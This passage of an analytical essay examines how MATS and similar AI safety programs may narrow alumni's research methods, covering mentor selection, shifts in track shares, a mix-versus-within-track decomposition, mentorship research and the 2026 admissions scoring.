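The judges also became 16 to 17 percentage points more likely to vote against labour and environmental agencies in appeals. In criminal cases, they became about 6 points more likely to impose a prison sentence. The increase was 8 points for non-drug crimes, but smaller and statistically insignificant for drug crimes. Ash and colleagues connect this difference to lecturers such as Friedman, who favoured legalising drugs.

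In some versions of the analysis, judges' votes on agencies were already changing before they took the course, so Ash and colleagues couldn't rule out that some judges signed up because their views were shifting. The main analysis also leaves out judges who never attended. When the researchers included them, the effect on language was no longer significant, possibly because those judges were learning economics elsewhere. People who don't attend AI safety training programs could easily learn the same ideas too, because anyone can read the forums and do ARENA's exercises online.

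More importantly, all of these results are average shifts, which don't show convergence. If every judge had moved the same distance towards economics, the judges would have differed from each other as much as before. An analyst could use the same data to check whether the spread changed, by calculating each judge's average language score before and after the course and comparing the standard deviations across judges.

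The design would only partly carry over to MATS or ARENA. Neither program admits people in the order they apply, though ARENA's winter 2026 cohort included four people who had impressed it in earlier rounds but couldn't attend until then. Many fellows also arrive with no publications, whereas judges write many opinions both before and after a course. Nobody assigns research topics at random, and a fellow who moves from game theory to interpretability will use different words even if their view of the risk stays the same.

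A program could avoid some of these problems by giving fellows a common task. For example, it could ask them to rank ten anonymous research proposals when they arrive and ten comparable ones when they leave, and to explain each choice briefly. This would be the nearest equivalent to having judges rule on similar cases, and it would measure fellows' decisions as well as their vocabulary.

### Why co-authors may not share a framing

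Co-authorship records are another possible source of evidence, because they are public and cover thousands of people. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used them to study the divide between AI safety and AI ethics, a field concerned with present harms such as bias. They collected 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and scored each paper by its share of safety keywords as opposed to ethics keywords. They then scored each author based on their papers.

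They then linked authors who had written together, leaving out anyone with only one paper. In this network, 83.1% of ties joined authors from the same community, a higher share than when they shuffled the labels at random or rewired the ties. Safety and ethics researchers were also less likely to be connected through chains of co-authors, with 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs connected within five steps, compared with 21.5% in the shuffled networks.

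The method itself produces part of the 83.1%. A joint paper creates a tie between two authors and also adds the same keywords to both of their scores, so co-authors will tend to get similar labels. The two groups are also less distinct than the 83.1% suggests, since 51% of authors in the network had both safety and ethics keywords.

Even a perfect map of who works with whom wouldn't show what they believe. Roytburg and Miller say their results measure social and institutional separation, which doesn't necessarily mean the two communities ignore each other's ideas. Co-authors may work together because they share an office or have complementary skills, and may disagree about why their paper matters. People who have never worked together may have read the same essays and reached the same conclusions.

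The same method could show whether MATS alumni form a separate cluster, or several clusters around particular mentors. To learn about framings, an analyst would also need a belief survey to check whether people who write together give more similar answers than people who don't. The survey would have to include answers from before the collaboration began, since people often choose co-authors who already agree with them.

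## How changes in mentors shape what alumni work on

Suppose a program replaces five mentors who study models' internals with five who write behavioural tests. The next cohort's papers will look quite different, even if no mentor changed how they do research and every fellow would have been willing to do either kind of work. Someone comparing the two groups of alumni would see less work on internals and might attribute the decline to fashion or the teaching, when it came from the change in mentors.

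MATS has changed its mix of mentors a lot since early 2024. It has published enough figures to follow the change until about the end of 2025, when it reorganised its tracks.

### How MATS chose its mentors

For the winter 2023–24 cohort, MATS's executive team picked mentors from researchers who had submitted forms expressing interest. The team knew how much influence this gave it. MATS had about 60 fellows in a field of roughly 500 technical researchers, so backing too many mentors with one style of research could have accidentally steered the whole field. MATS then decided to bring in outside advisors.

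MATS used the new process for winter 2024–25 and published a detailed account of it. Eighty-seven people applied to be mentors and asked for about 223 fellows in total, but MATS planned to admit only 80. To find advisors, MATS listed about 100 candidates and invited about 30, of whom 12 were available. The 12 advisors came from safety nonprofits, AI companies' safety teams, policy think-tanks and grantmakers. Most worked in several fields. Six worked on interpretability and six on control or red teaming, but only one on agent foundations.

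The advisors rated each applicant from 1 to 10 and suggested how many fellows that applicant should have. They mostly rated people in their own areas, and the median applicant had four ratings. MATS generally accepted applicants with an average rating of 7 or more. It also took some rated between 5 and 7, to widen the range of research and to counter biases its advisors might have. In some neglected areas, it paid special attention to the specialists' ratings.

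With this method, a 7 may not mean the same thing in every area. If the advisors who rate interpretability are strict and those who rate governance are generous, a single cut-off will favour governance. MATS took account of advisors' confidence and conflicts of interest, but doesn't mention adjusting for how generous they were.

The table shows the results by track. "Agency" includes agent foundations, cooperation between AI systems, and research on how AI could learn human values. The only figures I calculated are simple ratios of MATS's counts, which cover 86 of the 87 applicants.

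| Track | Applicants | Accepted mentors | Acceptance rate | Fellows | Fellows per mentor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and control | 18 | 11 | 61% | 24 | 2.2 |
| Evaluations | 14 | 8 | 57% | 17 | 2.1 |
| Interpretability | 24 | 7 | 29% | 18 | 2.6 |
| Governance and strategy | 15 | 6 | 40% | 8 | 1.3 |
| Agency | 15 | 6 | 40% | 10 | 1.7 |
| Total | 86 | 38 | 44% | 77 | 2.0 |

Interpretability had the most applicants and the lowest acceptance rate. Half of the advisors worked on it, so a lack of sympathetic raters probably doesn't explain the low rate. MATS had already decided to reduce the share of mechanistic interpretability. But it hasn't published ratings by track, so outsiders can't tell whether these applicants scored lower or MATS passed over them to balance the cohort.

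Interpretability made up 28% of applicants and 18% of mentors, but 23% of fellows, because its accepted mentors received more fellows each than mentors in any other track. A study of alumni should use the share of fellows, since a mentor with one fellow has much less effect on the cohort than a mentor with eight.

Choosing the mentors barely narrowed the range of tracks. The effective number of tracks, out of a maximum of five, was 4.8 among mentor applicants and 4.7 among accepted mentors. It fell to 4.4 among fellows because governance and agency mentors took fewer fellows each. The tracks are broad, so these figures could miss narrowing within a track.

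### Can outsiders check the selection?

MATS calls its process a "chain of trust", in which advisors select mentors, mentors select fellows, and fellows often select their projects. In the comments, a reader objected that the published statistics weren't enough to "independently audit a trust chain". For example, knowing that an advisor is interested in AI control doesn't help much in assessing their judgement. The reader wanted MATS to name the advisors, or at least those who agreed to be named.

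MATS replied that it had promised not to reveal advisors' identities without their consent, so that the advisors could give honest ratings without fear of reprisals. It compared the process to anonymous peer review at a journal, where integrity depends on the editors, who in this case were MATS's staff and its main funders. The reader answered that anonymous peer review is fairly recent and, in their opinion, doesn't have a great track record.

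MATS later named ten of the 12 advisors, and said that the other two had asked not to be named. *AI Safety Fieldbuilding*, a slide presentation by Kidd, lists six of the ten as mentors for summer 2024: Lawrence Chan, Marius Hobbhahn, Neel Nanda, Ethan Perez, Lee Sharkey and Buck Shlegeris. So established mentors had considerable influence over who would join them. MATS ignored any ratings that advisors gave themselves, but advisors could still favour other people who shared their approach.

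For summer 2025, MATS kept the ten named advisors and added at least five more, including Jesse Clifton and Caspar Oesterheld, who work on cooperation between AI systems. Their addition probably helped that area, which only two of the original 12 covered.

Advisors' names alone don't show how anyone voted. MATS could also publish the average rating for each track, separately for advisors who work in that track and those who don't. Comparing the two averages would show whether advisors consistently rated their own field higher. It wouldn't reveal what anyone thought of a particular colleague, except perhaps in fields with only one or two advisors.

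### How the mix changed

The table shows how the three largest areas changed after MATS decided to cut back on mechanistic interpretability. The summer 2024 row is MATS's plan, and the summer 2025 row is a count of the 71 posters in a gallery that MATS (2025) published.

| Cohort | What the percentages measure | Interpretability | Oversight and control | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023–24 | Fellows' research | 44% | 17% | 18% |
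| Summer 2024 | Planned share of fellows' research | 35% | 27% | 17% |
| Winter 2024–25 | Fellows, by mentor's track | 23% | 31% | 22% |
| Summer 2025 | Posters, by track | 15% | 30% | 20% |

The summer 2024 plan seems to have been roughly carried out, since 13 of the 39 entries in Kidd's list of mentors (33%) are listed under interpretability. By the following winter, interpretability's share of fellows was about half what it had been a year earlier.

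This is the best published evidence that mentor supply shapes what a cohort works on. Interpretability was still the most popular area among prospective fellows and mentors when MATS planned the summer 2024 cohort, and it had the most mentor applicants for the following winter, so a lack of interest doesn't explain the drop. In winter 2023–24, Nanda alone supervised 10 of the 63 fellows, so changing the size of that one stream could have moved interpretability's share by several percentage points.

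MATS doesn't fully control the supply of mentors, though. In summer 2023, it approached seven governance and strategy researchers, and only one was interested in mentoring. Before the next year's cohorts, it approached 25, and seven more were interested. One commenter who worked in AI policy argued that fellows' interests resulted largely from MATS's choice of mentors and fellows, and that MATS should move much further towards governance. MATS replied that the main constraint was finding mentors, partly because other fellowships already employed many of them.

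The further fall in interpretability's share in summer 2025 is less certain, because some posters had two or three presenters. Interpretability accounted for 15% of the posters, but 16 of the 88 people named on them (18%) presented interpretability work. Both shares were lower than the previous winter's 23%.

Some of the change also came from mentors who stayed. Kidd's 2024 list puts Alex Turner and Erik Jenner under interpretability, but their fellows' 2025 posters are all under oversight and control. David Lindner's classification changed in the opposite direction. These mentors may have changed their research, or MATS may have classified similar research differently.

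Track names are only a rough guide to methods. One 2025 interpretability poster used simple language model tools to find biases in reward models, which score other models' answers during training. A poster listed under evaluations used probing and activation steering, which both work on a model's internals. According to MATS, Nanda's interpretability stream in summer 2026 included black-box methods, such as reading a model's written reasoning. Nanda has worked with about 60 MATS fellows, so a change of method in that stream could affect many alumni without changing their track labels.

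The labels also changed. Kidd's list had seven categories, and MATS used five the following winter. In summer 2025, it had a separate category for security. When selecting fellows for summer 2026, MATS used five new tracks: Empirical, Policy and Strategy, Technical Governance, Theory, and Compute Infrastructure. It now has seven tracks again and groups interpretability, control, oversight and evaluations under Empirical.

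Merging categories can make a cohort look much less varied. If MATS had combined the three largest tracks of winter 2024–25, 77% of fellows would have been in the merged track, and the effective number of tracks would have been 1.6 instead of 4.4. Splitting categories makes a cohort look more varied, as with the summer 2025 posters, where the effective number is 5.2 with security as a separate category but would be 4.6 if the security posters were under governance.

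These changes are easy to overlook because MATS's page on the summer 2024 cohort uses some of the later track names. An analyst who used the same categories for every cohort could extend the series with posters from the winter 2026 session, to which all 87 fellows contributed, according to MATS (2026).

### Separating a change in mentors from a change in methods

Once an analyst has consistent categories, some simple arithmetic can separate the effect of the mix from changes within each track. Let sₖ be the share of fellows in track k, and mₖ the share of fellows in that track who use a particular method. The method's share of the whole cohort is:

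M = Σ sₖmₖ

Suppose that 90% of interpretability fellows use a method and 10% of other fellows do. If half the cohort works on interpretability, the overall share is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 50%. If interpretability then shrinks to 20% of the cohort, the overall share becomes 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 26%. The share falls by almost half, although fellows in each track are as likely to use the method as before.

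In practice, the mix and the methods will often change together. The total change can be split like this:

ΔM = Σ m̄ₖΔsₖ + Σ s̄ₖΔmₖ

Here Δ means the change between two cohorts, and a bar means the average of the two. The first sum is the part of the total change due to changes in the mix of tracks, and the second is the part due to changes within tracks. Demographers use the same approach to compare death rates between countries whose populations differ in age.

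The table applies the formula to three invented cases. In all of them, the share of fellows working on interpretability falls from 50% to 20%. At first, 90% of interpretability fellows and 10% of the others use the method.

| What happens within the tracks | Overall share | Due to the mix | Due to changes within tracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 50% to 26% | −24 points | 0 |
| Use falls to 60% in interpretability and rises to 20% elsewhere | 50% to 28% | −18 points | −4 points |
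| Use stays at 90% in interpretability and rises to 40% elsewhere | 50% to 50% | −19.5 points | +19.5 points |

The last case is the most misleading. The gap between interpretability and the other tracks has shrunk from 80 points to 50, which means that fellows in different tracks now work more alike. A simple count would miss this convergence because the fall in interpretability places has kept the overall share the same.

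Interpretability fell from 44% to 23% of MATS fellows between the two winters. If 90% of interpretability fellows and 10% of the others had used the method both times, that change alone would have cut the method's overall share from 45% to 28%. Researchers who compare alumni from those winters should therefore expect a difference of about this size in methods closely tied to interpretability, even if training and fashion had no effect.

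The result depends on whether the analyst groups fellows by track or by stream. Replacing two interpretability mentors with two who use different methods would count as a change within the track in the first case, but as a change in the mix of streams in the second. It's therefore worth doing the calculation both ways. Only mentors who were in both cohorts can show whether methods changed within a stream.

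A change caused by the mix of mentors can still be a problem. If a program stopped taking theory mentors, its alumni would produce a narrower range of work, even if nobody changed their methods. If the calculation shows that most of the change comes from the mix, changing the syllabus probably won't do much, and the program should look at which mentors it accepts and how many fellows it assigns to each.

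### Do alumni keep their mentors' methods?

A change in mentors will have a lasting effect on the field mainly if alumni keep their mentors' methods after they leave.

Nanda has said that fellows often, but not always, want to stay in the field they worked in at MATS. Adam Karvonen, who worked with Nanda on sparse autoencoders in 2024, branched out and a year later presented a poster on training models to introspect and on verifying AI computations. Owain Evans mentored the new project, so the change may reflect Evans's influence as much as Karvonen's independence.

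The best evidence on mentors comes from academic science. Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020), in *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, studied 37,157 mentors and protégés in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics, and the almost 1.2 million papers they published between 1960 and 2017. Good students tend to find good mentors, which makes it hard to tell what the mentor contributes. The researchers therefore grouped mentors who had similar records on 11 measures, such as citations, number of students and university rank. One mentor in each group later won a scientific prize, and the researchers compared the protégés of these future prizewinners with those of the other mentors.

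After controlling for other factors, Ma and colleagues estimated that protégés of future prizewinners were 2.1 times more likely to win a prize. But protégés were more successful if they studied different topics from their mentors and coauthored only a small share of their papers with them. The researchers suggest that the best mentors pass on tacit knowledge, such as how to choose problems and frame research questions, which protégés can apply to new topics.

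If that's right, alumni could move to new topics while keeping much of what they learned from a mentor. Someone who leaves an interpretability stream to study biosecurity might still design experiments the same way, but a count of topics would make them look independent of the mentor. However, the study didn't measure tacit knowledge or methods directly. The matching also can't rule out that future prizewinners were better at spotting talented students. Most of these protégés had trained for years as doctoral students, whereas a MATS fellow may have only 12 weeks with a mentor.

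The study is also about which protégés succeed, not how many stay close to their mentors. *Exaptation* (Xing, Sun and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to answering the second question, using half a million mentorship records in chemistry, neuroscience and physics. It groups each mentor and mentee's papers into topics according to which papers other researchers cited together. In all three fields, mentees who worked only on topics their mentor had never studied were the smallest group. Among the most cited fifth of mentees, the majority combined their mentor's topics with new ones.

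Some of this overlap is inevitable because Xing and colleagues included papers that mentees wrote with their mentors. Anyone with enough joint papers would share at least one topic. A study of alumni should exclude these papers. It could then use Xing and colleagues' measure R, the share of a mentee's topics that the mentor has not worked on, but count recipes instead of topics. An alumnus who has used four recipes, one of which the mentor never used, would score 1/4. Many MATS alumni have only one or two papers, so the measure would be useful only as an average over many people.

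Staying close to a mentor's work may also help early in a career. *Advisor–Advisee Research Overlap and Its Implications for Scientists’ Early-Career Performance* found that, among 11,289 US biomedical scientists, those whose research overlapped more with their advisor's had better early-career funding. This is compatible with Ma and colleagues' findings, since prizes usually come much later. MATS is about five years old, so all its alumni are still in the period when keeping to a mentor's approach might help. Some may branch out once they have secure jobs.

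People who stay in research may also be unusually similar to their mentors. In the life sciences, *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers* found that trainees whose publications more closely resembled their mentors' were more likely to continue in academia and train their own students. If the same is true in AI safety, alumni who are still publishing will resemble their mentors more than alumni in general do.

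### A test using papers written without the mentor

The cleanest test would compare the methods in two sets of papers: those that alumni started after the program and wrote without their mentor, and those that each mentor published before the fellow arrived. Using the mentor's earlier papers would avoid counting a method the fellow introduced to the mentor as the mentor's influence. Coders would record each paper's methods without knowing who wrote it.

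The next step is to compare each alumnus's methods with those of their own mentor and of other mentors in the same track and cohort. Alumni will often match their mentor because many people in the track use the same methods. The comparison also needs to account for alumni's earlier work, because mentors help choose their fellows and may prefer people who already work as they do.

Suppose 20% of fellows' papers from before the program match their future mentor's recipe, and 15% match that of a typical other mentor in the track. After the program, the figures are 40% and 25%. The gap has grown from 5 points to 15, so the mentor's influence could account for about 10 points. To check whether chance could explain this increase, the analyst could randomly reassign alumni to mentors within each track and cohort a thousand times and see how often the gap grows by at least that much.

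Many fellows have no papers from before the program, so the analyst might have to use project descriptions from their applications. Alumni who join their mentor's organisation may use its methods because their colleagues do, so the analyst should report results for these alumni separately.

Shared streams make it harder to say who someone's mentor is. In summer 2026, dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and other organisations pitched projects to fellows in one large stream, and some projects had several mentors. But this arrangement could also provide a better comparison, because fellows tried out projects and submitted their preferences before being assigned to one. If two fellows had the same first choice and only one got it, any later difference between them is less likely to come from their original interests, though this depends on how the organisers decided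 between them.

Ideally, the analyst would repeat the comparison over several years. If alumni's work continues to resemble their own mentor's much more than other mentors', its variety will largely depend on the variety of mentors. If it increasingly resembles the work of every mentor in the track, alumni are converging on a common way of working, and more varied mentors might not be enough to prevent it.

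## What application records show about selection

Admission can make a program's alumni similar in their methods even if nobody changes how they work during the program. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 applicants already run experiments on language models and 400 come from other fields. If the program admits 10% of the first group and 2.5% of the second, it gets 60 experimenters and 10 others. The share of experimenters then rises from 60% of applicants to 86% of fellows before the program starts.

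The best evidence on whether real admissions work like this is the unsigned May 2026 analysis that also supplied the publication counts by cohort. It isn't on MATS's website, and where its written summaries contradict its tables, the tables are safer to rely on.

MATS's official pages confirm the outline. MATS describes a multi-stage process for the 120 places in summer 2026 and tells applicants that about 4–7% get in. The analysis reports 126 offers for 2,203 applicants, or 5.7%. Only the analysis gives the scoring formula and the figures on who got through.

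### How MATS chose fellows for summer 2026

In earlier MATS cohorts, streams mostly reviewed their own applicants. For summer 2026, MATS introduced a central review. Applicants first described their background and motivation and chose tracks, and a language model screened out those who clearly fell short. A language model then graded the remaining applications against a rubric. About 600 people advanced based on their composite scores and applied to particular streams. Each stream ranked the people it wanted, and MATS made about 120 offers.

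MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* counts 804 people at the final stage, not 600. Part of the difference is probably because the policy and governance tracks had their own rubric and some people got in by other routes. The table shows how many people at each stage had chosen each track. Applicants could choose several, so the columns add up to more than the number of people. The bottom row gives the effective number for these choices.

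| Track | Applied | Reached mentor review | Ranked by at least one stream | Received an offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical | 1,683 | 638 | 147 | 107 |
| Theory | 687 | 229 | 75 | 36 |
| Policy and Strategy | 445 | 201 | 30 | 17 |
| Technical Governance | 373 | 157 | 25 | 20 |
| Compute Infrastructure | 277 | 69 | 14 | 6 |
| Effective number of tracks | 3.2 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 2.6 |

The central screen left the mix of tracks almost unchanged. The mix narrowed afterwards, when mentors ranked applicants and MATS filled a limited number of places. Of the ranked applicants who had chosen Empirical, 73% received an offer, compared with 48% of those who had chosen Theory. This gap seems to reflect a shortage of theory places more than a dislike of theorists, so the supply of mentors probably explains some of it. Applicants also may not end up in the track they chose.

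MATS has kept a central application stage for winter 2027, in which empirical applicants take one or two standard assessments of research taste and technical skill before they choose streams.

### What the composite score rewards

In the Empirical track, research skills make up half of the composite score, technical execution 35% and soft skills 15%. Technical execution is in turn half machine learning engineering, 30% software engineering and 20% mathematics. The formula is:

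composite = 0.50 × r × research + 0.35 × technical + 0.15 × soft skills

Here r is a multiplier for how relevant the applicant's experience is to the streams they applied to. The next table shows its effect on someone with a research score of 80, assuming for simplicity that all scores are out of 100.

| Experience | Multiplier | Research score after multiplier | Points towards composite |
|---|---|---|---|
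| Direct | 1.0 | 80 | 40 |
| Adjacent | 0.85 | 68 | 34 |
| Distant | 0.60 | 48 | 24 |

Distant experience lowers this person's composite score by 16 points. To offset that through technical execution, they would need to score 46 points higher out of 100 in that category. Soft skills couldn't fully offset it, since going from 0 to 100 adds only 15 points to the composite.

MATS's actual composite runs from 0 to 4, and on that scale the same loss would be 0.64. *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* reports an average composite of 2.46 for Empirical applicants who reached mentor review and 1.78 for nearly all of those who didn't. A strong researcher with distant experience would therefore lose almost as much as the 0.68-point difference between those averages.

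The multiplier favours different methods in different streams. An economist's experience might count as distant for an interpretability stream but direct for an AI policy stream. The main effect should be to select fellows whose experience resembles their own stream's existing work. This most hurts applicants whose method no stream uses yet, who are also the most likely to introduce a new approach.

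MATS set these multipliers by judgement. MATS's *Are the composite weights right?* later tried others and found that none predicted mentors' choices noticeably better. So the multipliers fit mentors' preferences fairly well, but this doesn't show that people with distant experience do worse research.

The same test estimated which weights would best predict mentors' choices. Mathematics rose from 7% of the composite to 23%, and machine learning engineering fell from 17.5% to zero. If these estimates are right, the central score tilts the pool towards machine learning engineers more than mentors would. But the estimates are rough, because the sample included only 65 people whom mentors had ranked, and applicants who are good at one technical skill are often good at the others.

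The composite score is a strong filter. MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* divides Empirical applicants into fifths by score. Nearly everyone in the top fifth reached mentor review, compared with 16% of the bottom fifth. Streams ranked 29% of the top fifth and less than 1% of the bottom fifth. High scorers also tended to appear on more streams' lists, which suggests mentors' tastes overlap somewhat.

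Mentors still chose many low scorers when they had the chance. MATS's *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* shows that streams ranked 19% of applicants in the bottom tenth by score and 30% of those in the third tenth. These percentages imply that 33 of the 130 ranked applicants in that sample came from the bottom four tenths. The document nevertheless recommends a strict minimum score, around the 30th to 40th percentile of Empirical applicants at mentor review, on the grounds that people below it have almost no chance. A minimum at the 40th percentile would have removed a quarter of the applicants mentors wanted, and they may well have had strengths that the score misses.

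Fourteen low scorers still reached mentors because they were in the top 10% on a coding test, and streams ranked five of them. Streams ranked none of the 14 lowest scorers who had advanced in the normal way. The groups are small, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a second route can find good people whom the main score rejects.

### Ranking AI risks in the expected order

MATS gave each applicant's ranking of AI risks a score from 0 to 100 based on how closely it matched a reference order. If mentors mostly take applicants with high scores, fellows will arrive with similar views about which risks matter.

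MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* found that streams ranked 15.1% of applicants in the top fifth on this score and 3.8% of those in the bottom fifth. A randomly chosen ranked applicant would have a higher score than a randomly chosen unranked one about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Among Empirical applicants who had reached mentor review, the figure was 61%. MATS attributes most of the relationship to the earlier screening, but the fall from 65% to 61% suggests that much of it survived that screening.

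The relationship doesn't prove that mentors chose people for their views on risk. Someone who has spent a year around AI safety researchers may rank risks in the expected order and also write a better application. MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* found that adding the risk score to the composite raised the success rate from 68% to about 70%, a gain small enough to be chance.

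The table in the risk analysis also allows a rough estimate of how much the spread of scores narrowed. The average score was about 69 for all applicants and 77 for those whom streams ranked. Ignoring differences within each fifth, the standard deviation was about 19 for all applicants and 17 for the ranked group. So the applicants mentors wanted were closer to the reference on average, but their scores were still nearly as spread out as those of the whole pool.

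This estimate could understate how much actual opinions narrowed. Two people who score 95 must have ranked the risks almost identically, but two who score 40 can disagree with each other as much as they disagree with the reference. Measuring the narrowing properly would require the rankings themselves.

Streams were barely more likely to rank applicants who had taken part in more kinds of AI safety activity, such as courses and research programs. A ranked applicant had a higher count of these activities than an unranked one only 53% of the time. This is some evidence against the idea that MATS simply rewards people for collecting fellowships, though a weekend course and a year of research add equally to the count.

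### References and the advice to applicants

Who recommends an applicant matters more. MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* reports that streams ranked 19.6% of applicants who had a referee at an AI safety organisation and 7.2% of those who didn't. The second group includes people who gave no usable references, often because they dropped out early. Excluding them raises the second figure to 8.9%.

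A referee at a safety organisation has usually seen the applicant's work, so the applicant may already have learned that organisation's methods. If MATS prefers such applicants, it will tend to admit newcomers who already work like established researchers. This effect is limited, because only 49 of the 189 applicants whom streams ranked had such a referee. Applicants with references from government and policy organisations were also more likely to be ranked (12.2% against 8.3%), although the written summary describes these references as a negative sign.

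In the previous cohort, mentors rated fellows with a safety-organisation referee slightly higher during the program (7.65 out of 10, compared with 7.31). MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* found that knowing whether a fellow had such a referee didn't improve predictions of these ratings once reviewers' scores were taken into account. Favouring applicants with such referees may therefore narrow the pool without much gain in quality, though this test used only 59 fellows.

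MATS's requirements also influence people before they apply. Its advice page recommends research programs such as SPAR and PIBBSS, technical courses such as ARENA, and publishing research to build a track record and gain references. In its notes on the January 2026 interview with Kidd, The Cognitive Revolution says that, in practice, applicants need some tangible research output to get in.

About a quarter of the summer 2026 applicants had applied before. According to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, streams ranked 15.2% of them, compared with 6.2% of first-time applicants. Many returning applicants may have been strong candidates who had narrowly missed out. But someone who was rejected once, worked through ARENA's exercises, did a SPAR project and then got into MATS would arrive knowing the common tools. In a study of MATS alone, this would look like a selection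 effect, even though training elsewhere had caused it. Such training could also make unsuccessful applicants more like fellows, which would hide some of MATS's influence in any comparison between the two groups.

### Different streams choose different people

A shared score makes streams more likely to select the same people, but mentors' own choices can reduce that overlap. MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* groups Empirical streams by research area and estimates how strongly each skill predicts that a stream in the group will rank an applicant. A positive number means that applicants with more of the skill are more likely to be ranked, after accounting for their other skills.

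| Skill | Interpretability | Dangerous capability evaluations | Control and oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research, after the relevance multiplier | +0.81 | +0.10 | +0.25 |
| Machine learning engineering | +0.23 | +0.31 | +0.23 |
| Software engineering | +0.09 | +0.14 | +0.49 |
| Mathematics | +1.16 | −0.11 | +0.15 |
| Soft skills | +0.21 | −0.43 | +0.46 |

Each number is the change in the log-odds of being ranked when the skill rises by one standard deviation. In interpretability, a one-standard-deviation increase in mathematics multiplies the odds by e^1.16, or about 3.2. In control and oversight, it multiplies them by about 1.2. According to the written summary, control streams weigh mathematics strongly negatively, but the coefficient in the table is small and positive.

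Mentors in each group of streams chose from much the same people. Each group received applications from about 600 to 700 of the roughly 1,000 applicants at the final stage, by the broadest count, so many must have applied to more than one group. The differences therefore probably reflect what mentors wanted as well as who applied. If mathematicians go to interpretability and software engineers to control, the cohort can stay varied even though each stream becomes more uniform.

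The estimates are uncertain. Streams ranked only 41 applicants in interpretability and about 60 in each of the other groups, and many applicants lacked complete scores. One stream belongs to two groups. The negative figure for soft skills in the evaluations group is hard to explain unless applicants can score well on the rubric for something those mentors don't need.

Data on individual streams are inconclusive. MATS's *How consistent are streams with the central composite?* compares the composite with how each of 25 streams ranked its chosen applicants. The correlations range from −0.60 to +0.88, which the analysis treats as a substantial difference between streams. But most streams ranked ten people or fewer, so chance would have produced about as much spread if every stream had ranked its applicants without regard to the composite.

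Applicants' preferences also sort people into streams. MATS's *Stream–applicant matching* reports that, of the 108 people who accepted an offer, 40 joined their first-choice stream and 66 joined one of their top three. Fellows in the same stream will often have shared an interest before they met their mentor.

### Execution or strategic understanding?

In late 2025, several critics commenting on Kidd's post *AI safety undervalues founders* argued with Kidd about what MATS should select for. Kidd said MATS had raised its bar with every cohort. One critic thought the quality of the typical participant had fallen for several cohorts. The critic said half the participants finished the program unable to really explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival, even if they were better machine learning researchers than their predecessors.

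Kidd disputed the "half", noting that MATS had accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 but only 4.3% in summer 2025. He agreed that more and more mentors care mainly about research execution, usually in machine learning, and less about knowledge of AI safety strategy. He considered this a good thing, since many mentors believe that people can learn strategy and research taste on the job.

The critic accepted that people often can, but was pessimistic about recruiting those who don't seem to care deeply about the risk. The critic argued that large organisations want people to carry out existing research, so a program that serves those organisations will face pressure to train such people even if the field needs more who can set direction.

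Selecting applicants for skill at running experiments does little harm if good experimenters later learn to judge which experiments matter. Otherwise, the field could fill up with people who are very good at carrying out other people's agendas.

The evidence on both sides is weak. A low acceptance rate shows that competition has grown, but not what the admitted applicants are good at. Kidd also cited rising mentor ratings and coding scores. In the 2026 analysis, MATS reports that average mentor ratings stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 over the four cohorts before summer 2026, which supports neither a steady rise nor a steady fall. Mentors may also have raised their expectations as the program grew.

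Coding scores predicted who got into three of those cohorts, but had almost no relationship with how mentors later rated the fellows. Coding ability could still matter a lot among applicants and very little among fellows who can all code well. A commenter on *Yale EA's fellowship application scores were not predictive*, a post about a student fellowship, gave the example of professional basketball players, whose height has little to do with their pay even though teams have good reason to choose tall people.

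The composite gives no explicit weight to strategic understanding, which supports the critic's description. But mentors were more likely to want applicants whose risk rankings matched the reference. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* also found that mentors who rated a fellow highly on research execution tended to rate them highly on AI safety knowledge. Fellows who are strong in one may tend to be strong in the other, or mentors may rate fellows they like highly on everything.

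Someone who attended MATS in both 2023 and 2025 thought that quality had dropped slightly. They remembered more impressive people in the 2023 cohort, but also more who were very incompetent. In the 2025 cohort, they met some people who had apparently never thought much about existential risk, though most were very concerned about it. One person's memory is weak evidence, but it suggests that the range of ability narrowed, which a comparison of average quality would not show.

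Selecting for strategic understanding could also make fellows more alike. If selectors want applicants who can explain the standard case for existential risk, they will probably admit people who frame the problem in more similar ways. Selecting for execution would make fellows' skills more similar, but might admit people with a wider range of opinions about the main danger.

### Measuring variety among the people admitted

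MATS tells applicants that there is no single "MATS profile" and that many successful fellows come from fields such as mathematics, physics, policy research and security studies. The 31 parts of the 2026 analysis cover scores, references, education, demographics and later publications, but none measures how varied fellows' methods were when they arrived. Even a mild preference for applicants who use familiar methods could narrow the range of methods in a cohort much more than strict selection for ability would.

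MATS could measure the effect of selection by coding the recipes in a random sample of applicants' earlier projects, the same way as in alumni papers. Suppose that, in samples of equal size, the effective number of recipes was 6 among all applicants, 5 among those who reached mentor review and 4 among those admitted. The central screen and the mentors' choices would each account for a drop of 1. If the number among the same fellows fell to 3 a year after the program, training might explain the last drop, but so might their new jobs or changes across the field. Comparing the fellows with the 63 people on the summer 2026 waitlist could help separate these explanations.

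The switch to central review offers another test. If selecting by a common score makes fellows more alike, the summer 2026 fellows should have arrived with a narrower range of methods than the cohorts that streams mostly chose themselves. The comparison would need to adjust for the change in mentors.

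## Comparing alumni with people who did not attend

To find out whether a program changed how people work, an analyst needs to estimate what they would have done without it. In 2026, an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety audited 17 talent programs, including MATS, ARENA, SPAR, PIBBSS, ERA and AI Safety Camp. None had published a comparison group, a follow-up of rejected applicants or a randomised trial.

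The auditor used AI to search for programs' claims about their results, then checked every figure against the live web page. Only two programs gave the response rate of the survey behind their claims, and none had said before a cohort began how it would measure success. Programs that discussed what participants would have done otherwise relied only on the participants' own answers.

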